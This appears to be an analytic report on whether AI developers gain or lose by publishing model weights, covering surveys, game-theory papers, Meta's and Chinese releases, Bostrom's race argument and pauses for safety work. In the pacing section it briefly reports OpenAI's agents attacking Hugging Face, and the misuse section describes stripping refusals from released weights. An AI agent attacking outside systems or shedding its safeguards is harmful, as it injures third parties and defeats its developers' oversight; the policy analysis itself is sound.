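In the first survey, secrecy was the least effective of these methods for protecting products, and lead time and sales efforts were the most effective. By 1994, secrecy was about as effective as lead time for products and was the most effective method for manufacturing processes. The two surveys used different questions and samples, which may explain some of the change. Both are consistent with secrecy protecting processes better than products, because customers can take a product apart but rarely see the factory.

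A developer that publishes weights gives away the product but can keep much of the process secret, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. DeepSeek disclosed much more of its process in its technical reports. The logic of the 1994 survey suggests that a company that wants the benefits of open weights should be more careful about what it writes in the report than about the weights. That advice suits a developer that earns little from selling access, because anyone can host a model once its weights are published.

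Lead time and secrecy also overlap. A developer keeps its lead partly because rivals don't know how it built the model, so a company answering either survey could have credited the same profit to lead time or to secrecy. The high scores for lead time therefore don't show that a company could have published everything and kept its lead.

### Meta's change of course

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for releasing weights in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expected AI development to stay so competitive that publishing any one model would give away little advantage over the next best models. He also wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so a release wouldn't undercut its revenue.

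Both arguments fit the calculation. If rivals are about to match a model anyway, publishing it barely shortens the developer's lead. A developer that doesn't sell access has almost no monthly profit at risk, and hosts have no revenue to take from it. Meta, for example, earns its money from advertising, and a better model is useful in its apps even if others have it too.

Zuckerberg also described gains. He said Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. Meta also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones, and a widely used open model is valuable for that purpose even if it earns nothing.

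The second argument no longer held once Meta began selling access to its models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without the weights, which worried developers who had built products on its open Llama models. It later offered the model through a paid API. Osmani, a software engineer, noted Meta's aggressively low prices, and one user took them as a sign of pressure from Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2.

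Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. Meta trained Glimmer by distilling its closed model Muse Spark, according to Fortune (2026). *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta wouldn't say in September whether it would publish the weights of its new Muse Spark 1.3.

On October 15, Meta published a much larger model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active, and can run on two Apple desktop computers. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed (Kitson 2026: *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

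Publishing a weaker model while selling a better one is a sensible compromise for a company that also wants others to build on its models. The company loses fewer sales than if it published its best model, and rivals gain less, since some already have an equal model. But users also gain less, and will leave for a better open model if one appears. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model by early December, less than two months after Muse Spark Open came out.

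Zuckerberg also defended distillation in a second essay, published in August. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes him as wanting to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta would gain from that principle as long as its models trail those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its rivals would gain if Meta took the lead.

### Who favours open weights

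Chinese developers have different reasons for releasing weights because they have different things to sell. Alibaba owns China's leading cloud business. Interconnected reports that Alibaba has experimented with offering the most advanced version of Qwen only on that cloud, while it publishes smaller models for anyone to use. Moonshot has no large cloud and too few chips, so it needs other companies to serve K3 and tries to charge them for it. DeepSeek and Zhipu still put few conditions on some strong models, which helps them reach foreign customers who might not trust a Chinese API with their data.

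Amazon's position is closer to Alibaba's. It rents out chips and sells access to other companies' models, so it can earn money whether a customer runs Ergo, Claude or Kimi on its cloud. Ergo was 175 days behind the leading closed model when Amazon released it, so Amazon had almost no lead to lose. The release could still benefit Amazon if it leads customers to choose Amazon's cloud over a competitor's, or to run models on Amazon's own chips.

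More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter of July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It asks the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

Most of the signatories would profit from cheap models. AMD, Intel and Nvidia sell chips to run them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out those chips, and hosts such as Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI sell access to models that others paid to train. DoorDash, Uber and Spotify are possible buyers. These interests explain why competing companies agreed on the arguments, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

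OpenAI and Google signed too, although they keep their best models closed. Signing required little of them, since the letter contains no call to release models and both companies already publish smaller ones. Anthropic did not sign. The letter also defends distillation as a common technique, while accepting that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, also signed, which is relevant to how much weight to give his doubts about the importance of distillation.

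### Release as a move in a race

In the game analysed by Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, each developer chooses whether to open its model. A developer's position is its own scientific progress, plus what it gains from the outside community if it opens its model, plus what it gains from every rival that opens one. The game assumes that the winner takes everything, so

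payoff = own position − position of the best rival.

A developer should therefore open its model only if its gain from the community is larger than the resulting rise in the best rival's position. For example, suppose company A is at 100 points, B at 90 and C at 80. If A opens its model, it gains 3 points from the community and B gains 8. A's lead falls from 10 points to 5, so it should stay closed.

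C, by contrast, might gain 3 points by opening its model, while A would gain only 1 because it already knows most of what C knows. C's gap to the leader would then shrink from 20 points to 18. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers further behind have more reason to open their models, which fits Moonshot, Zhipu and Amazon better than it fits Anthropic.

Only the best rival matters, so a release can benefit a developer even when it helps another developer a lot. If A's release raises B from 90 to 91 and C from 80 to 91, the best rival's score has risen by only 1 point, while A has gained 3.

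Developers can also open a model partly, for instance by publishing the weights but not the data. Suppose A starts 10 points ahead of B and 20 ahead of C. Full openness would give A 5 points, B 1 and C 30, and partial openness gives each company a proportional share. A's lead over its closest rival grows until A has opened about a third of the model, when C catches up with B and A leads both by 11.4 points. Opening more of the model shrinks the lead because C gains more than A, and full openness would leave A 5 points behind C.

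In this game, rivals learn nothing from a closed model, an assumption that overstates the value of secrecy. Suppose B can gain 6 of the 8 points by studying A's outputs. If A stays closed, B is at 96 and A leads by 4. If A opens its model, A is at 103 and B at 98, so A leads by 5. A should now open the model, although it would have led by 10 by staying closed if B couldn't learn from outputs.

However, the payoff measures scientific progress, not money. The game has no customers, so it leaves out the possibility that A loses customers to hosts. A one-point gain in lead would be a poor reason to release a model if hosts then took most of the profit from it. The game also treats each gain as separate, so it counts the same trick twice when a company learns it from two open rivals.

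### Estimates from actual releases

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, try to infer developers' motives from their releases. They collected data on 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They assume that developers first choose how open to make each model, and that other companies then choose which model to build on.

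To measure openness, they score six things, including the weights, licence and training data, as 0, 0.5 or 1 and take the average. To measure adoption, they count the new models that people built on each one. They then estimate how openness affects adoption:

effect = 6.453 − 14.923 × quality,

where quality is the model's score on Artificial Analysis' index on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model of median quality (0.169), the effect is 3.9. If its developer fully opens one of the six parts, openness rises by a sixth and the odds of adoption nearly double. The effect becomes negative above a quality of 0.43. For the best model in the data, at 0.575, the same step cuts the odds by about 30%.

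Jamison and Yu suggest that most users can't run the best models on their own computers, so openness is less useful to them. Every model in the study had public weights, and the differences in openness came from licences, data and documentation. The result therefore doesn't show that a frontier developer would lose users by publishing weights.

The economists also find that 100 more models built on a developer's current model are associated with a quality score about 0.05 higher for its next model. They take this as evidence that developers learn from the people who use their models. But the estimate rests on only 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically weak. The association could also arise because companies with more money attract more users and build better successors, without learning anything from those users.

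The main conclusion is that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs, so developers must expect the rest to come later, through better models and more users. Of the four developers tested, only Alibaba's Qwen had an immediate benefit clearly above zero, which would make sense for a company that sells cloud computing.

The conclusion partly follows from the method. Jamison and Yu choose a cost of openness that would explain the releases they see, rather than observing that cost directly, and then ask what benefits would justify it. To find the cost, they assume an immediate benefit of 2.5 per adopter in the units of their calculation, but in the next step they estimate that benefit at 0.03. They tried repeating the two steps until the numbers agreed, but the procedure was unstable. If a developer released weights because of a founder's beliefs or a government's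 wishes, the method would count that motive as an expected future benefit.

In this analysis, too, rivals don't learn from outputs. Imitation appears only as a cost that rises with the square of openness and is zero for a closed model. Closed developers aren't players in the game. If rivals can copy a closed model through its API, its developer already bears part of that cost. Releasing the weights would then add less to it, so smaller future benefits would justify a release.

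*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) looks at a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model. The developer opens a weak model partly because the specialist's improvements make it easier to sell. The better the model is to begin with, the less the developer needs that help and the more likely it is to keep the model closed. Meta's decision to publish Muse Spark Open but not Muse Wonder fits this pattern.

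Qiu and colleagues also consider regulation, which can add to the gains from release. The EU's AI Act frees open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the developer earns money from them. According to Constantin, the exemption also excludes frontier models. The developers with the most to lose from publishing their weights can therefore expect little benefit from it.

### Prices in 2026 and the NTIA's judgment

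The NTIA judged in 2024 that open weights were "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry" because companies would still need computing power and other resources to build leading models. It expected more competition among the companies that build products on foundation models.

Prices for the best closed models support the first part. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and the same for Opus 5 in 2026. It charged $50 for Fable 5.1, while hosts were selling Kimi K3 for $15. Strong open-weight models came out throughout this period without forcing Anthropic to lower the price of its best models. But customers got a better model for the same $25, and Anthropic might have charged more if K3 and GLM-5.2 hadn't existed.

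Open-weight developers have raised prices too. 虎嗅网 reports that DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's peak-hour API price by 350% while keeping the model's permissive licence. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and use of its API still grew by 400%. If customers kept buying the same mix of services, its API revenue grew about ninefold. Developers couldn't raise prices like this if hosts always forced prices down to cost. Demand for AI was probably growing faster than the supply of chips, which would let hosts charge more as well.

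None of these figures measures market share. Zhipu's growth may have come from a low base, and it doesn't show how many customers left OpenAI or Anthropic. Jamison and Yu's adoption data cover only open-weight models, so a company that uses Claude through an API doesn't appear in them.

The list of leading developers also supports the NTIA's view. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ranked first at some point. All three had enormous computing resources, and no company reached first place by downloading another's weights.

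The judgment looks weaker for the companies just behind them. Cursor and Thinking Machines both used Kimi K2.5 to develop their own models, and Meta reportedly used other companies' open models to help train one of its own. The NTIA expected companies like Cursor to build products on open models, but some of them have become model developers.

The NTIA also warned that open weights could make a market look more competitive than it is. The seven hosts that sold K3 on its first day competed on price and speed, but they all depended on Moonshot for the next version. Cursor faces the same kind of dependence when it builds on another company's base model, and it plans to train its next one from scratch.

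## Whether closed weights buy time for safety work

Besides profit, a lead can give a company time to pause improvements to its model and work on making it safe before a competitor catches up. If publishing the weights shortens the lead, it also shortens this time.

### Bostrom's argument

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if developers published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as they could. He focused mainly on the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI and on what he calls the control problem, which is how to design AI that does what its designers intend.

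If every developer publishes its algorithms and code, only data and computing power can put one ahead. More developers come close to the leader, and its margin shrinks. Bostrom argues that the leader may then be unable to pause, or to accept a system that is safer but performs worse.

A pause matters most if some of the safety work can't begin until the AI is nearly finished. Bostrom's example is a safety measure that takes six months to design, build and test once everything else works. In a close race, a team that stops for those six months may lose the lead to a less careful one. This becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of waiting too, the chance that they all wait is 51% with three rivals but only 11% with ten.

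Bostrom gives the example of a safer system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If AI of a given ability becomes ten times faster every year, using the safer system sets a developer back two years. A developer three years ahead of its rivals could accept that delay without losing its lead, and could use the time to find a more efficient safety method or persuade other developers to accept limits, but a developer only a few months ahead could not.

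Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. It reduces the chance that one small group will control advanced AI. It also lets outsiders look for safety problems, and they may be less inclined than the developer to fool themselves about how safe a system is. Bostrom still worried most that a tighter race would add to the danger, though he called his conclusions tentative.

### Sharing code and sharing plans

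A company can publish its plans and keep its code secret, or the other way round. Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately.

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's judgment |
|---|---|
| Science, algorithms and code | Useful in the near term, but could tighten the race near the end |
| Safety methods and known risks | Good, as long as they don't reveal too much else |
| Current capabilities and expected progress | Helps society prepare, but might intensify the race |
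| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, partly because it builds trust |

*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), a comment on an earlier version of the paper, suggests dividing up the code as well. A developer could publish the part that defines an AI's goal and withhold the part that makes the AI good at achieving it. Outsiders could then check the goal without being able to build the AI.

Bostrom's list does not include weights. The closest item on it is code, because a rival can use either one directly. But publishing weights evens out competition less than he assumed openness would, because they come without most of the training method.

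The effect of a release also depends on when it happens. Bostrom points out that anything published long before the critical stage may have spread by then anyway. Suppose rivals would need four months to match a model without its weights. If the developer publishes the weights two years before anyone can build dangerous AI, rivals gain up to four months, but most of that gain will probably have disappeared by the time those two years have passed. If dangerous AI is only three months away, the same release could determine who builds it first.

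A developer could therefore publish its early models and keep later ones closed, as Meta has done with its best models. But if a company can stop publishing its models at any time, rivals can't rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom considers such a promise one of the main attractions of openness, because companies that expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush.

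Today's models may no longer count as early ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as soon as the summer of 2027.

### Six months' work with a four-month lead

Bostrom's argument compares open development with closed development, but open-weight developers catch up with closed models too, recently in about four to seven months. Closed weights therefore protect only the difference between two lags:

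extra time for safety = lead with closed weights − lead with open weights.

Suppose a company needs six months for a safety task. Its rivals would take four months to catch up if its weights were closed and two months if they were open. Closed weights give the company two extra months, but rivals still catch up before the company finishes the task. If the task took three months, the company would finish before rivals caught up only if its weights were closed.

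| Length of the safety task | Work left when a rival catches up: closed weights | Work left when a rival catches up: open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None |
| 3 months | None | 1 month |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | 10 months |

With these lags, closing the weights changes whether the company finishes in time only if the task takes between two and four months. On longer tasks, the extra two months help only if partly finished safety work has some value. The same range applies to safety measures that reduce a model's performance. For example, if a measure makes a model perform like one from three months earlier, the company stays a month ahead with closed weights but falls a month behind with open ones.

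The example probably exaggerates the harm from open weights. A company would not publish a model it was still trying to make safe, so its rivals could build only on its earlier models. They couldn't buy the new model's answers either, though the case of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that lacking those answers may not slow them much.

Open weights may also produce more safety work, because more people can do it. If 100 of the company's researchers work for four months, they put in 400 person-months, but with open weights and 150 outsiders, the larger group would put in 500 person-months in two months. This helps only if the outsiders work on problems that also affect the unreleased model.

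The closest rival is usually another closed developer. OpenAI drew roughly level with Anthropic in November 2026 without access to Anthropic's weights. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it, whether or not Anthropic released its weights.

In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's chief executive recalls delaying the first Claude by about six months because of doubts about its safety. During the delay, OpenAI released ChatGPT without having Claude's weights or answers to learn from.

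Copying can also make a pause last longer, because a follower that depends on the leaders slows down when they do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group that forecasts AI development, makes this argument about Chinese companies, which would have less to distil or steal if American ones slowed down. Suppose a follower normally improves as fast as the leaders but gets a third of its progress from copying them. If the leaders pause, it continues at two-thirds of its usual speed, so a four-month lead lasts

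4 / (1 − 1/3) = 6 months.

That would be enough for the whole task, but all the leaders would have to pause, because the follower could otherwise copy from one that hadn't. Nobody has measured the share well, as the dispute over Chinese distillation shows.

### Misuse

Publishing weights also makes misuse easier, even if it has no effect on who is ahead. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, ban an account or fix a faulty safeguard for every user at once. After a developer publishes the weights, anyone can cheaply train the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies. Krakovna raised a similar concern about releasing all the code for human-level AI, because anyone with enough computing power could run it and it would be hard to shut down.

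Publishing a model's weights could increase misuse without affecting competition, as the case of Mythos Preview shows. OpenAI had a model nearly as good at hacking within weeks, so publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026 might not have changed Anthropic's position against its closest rival. But it would have immediately given attackers a model whose safeguards they could remove. With the weights closed, the organisations that had access to Mythos Preview got about five months or more to fix their software before a comparable open-weight model appeared.

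Keeping weights closed protects against attackers only until some developer releases comparable weights. When Amazon released Ergo, it was already behind the best Chinese open-weight model, so keeping its weights closed would probably have denied attackers very little. The first company to release weights with a dangerous capability adds much more risk than those that follow.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

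On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend, and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no specific incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects.

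Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic really lost six weeks of progress, it would give up an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models, and perhaps its whole lead over OpenAI.

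It will probably lose much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and considers this slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can presumably test new methods on smaller models, then start the large training run in January with what they have learned.

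In summarizing the result, Lifland specifies that research continues, but not how rivals respond. Their response matters because a company that slows down alone can delay the first dangerous model by no more than its lead over its closest rival. Suppose Anthropic would build such a model on June 1 and OpenAI on June 11. Even if Anthropic stopped all its work for six weeks, OpenAI would still build its model on June 11, so the delay would be only ten days.

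If Anthropic is delayed by two to three days, the whole world is delayed only if Anthropic would otherwise have been first by at least that much, or if its rivals slow down too. If OpenAI would have been first anyway, Anthropic's delay does not change when the danger begins.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that this is far too short. But the wait applies to every new frontier model, so the waits could add up to more than a single training delay. Amodei has proposed a general rule of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. Lifland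 gives estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
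| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock explain that the waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one group's model and are very uncertain. Lifland's figures for the 14-day wait also assume that it stays in force the whole time AI is speeding up its own development.

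In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would provide about a tenth of a year and a 60-day wait about a third. Keeping 100 employees on alignment for a year would also add 100 person-years of safety work, even if dangerous AI arrived no later.

Anthropic delayed its training run when it was roughly level with OpenAI, so a close race doesn't rule out every pause. OpenAI also paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A six-month halt would set a company back much further. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure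 not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

If all the leaders slowed down together, none of them would need a lead over the others to do safety work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has said a pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. Closed weights would still matter, because such an agreement would protect the public only until a developer outside it caught up.

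A company also has to gain a lead before it can use it for safety work. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's effort to lead induces others to race. If Anthropic's progress made its rivals reach dangerous capabilities three months earlier, a two-month advantage from closed weights would not make up for the lost time.

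### Models for internal use only

A developer can hide more by keeping a model entirely for its own use. Rivals then cannot buy the model's answers, but the developer can still use it to speed up its own research. Hashim and colleagues describe a report suggesting that AI has greatly accelerated Anthropic's development, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

Suppose a company is three months ahead, and an internal model lets it make four months' progress in every three. If its rivals continue at the normal speed, its lead grows to seven months within a year. That would be enough time for Bostrom's six-month task. But the company would also have reached dangerous capabilities sooner, and the longer lead would help with safety only if the company then stopped to do safety work.

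A model's secrets can leak even if the company keeps the model internal. Westover (2026) warns in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that others could steal new algorithms from a company with poor security, even if it never releases or builds a dangerous model. A thief with enough chips could then use those algorithms to train its own dangerous model.

Outsiders also know less about what AI can do. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of anything on sale, a government that tests only public models will prepare for less capable AI than already exists. Bostrom distinguishes between code and capabilities, and a company can disclose what its models can do without publishing weights or selling answers. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

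annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a developer give an auditor a "hash" of each new model, a short fingerprint calculated from its weights. The developer could then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 later. The auditor could check which version the developer had registered without receiving the weights, and rivals would learn nothing they could copy.

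The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would go further and require developers to make a model public before using it for their own AI research. The public would then see every model speeding up research, but rivals could buy those models' answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that the rule would create perverse incentives. For example, a company might release a model before it was safe because its researchers wanted to use it.

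A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, would let developers decide whether to release their models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would bar the largest developers from using a new model for frontier AI research for a set period, but would let them test it and sell access to it. It would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on such research and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill, though they have also advised one of its sponsors. If a developer sold access during the waiting period, rivals could study the model's answers before the developer could use the model to build its next one.
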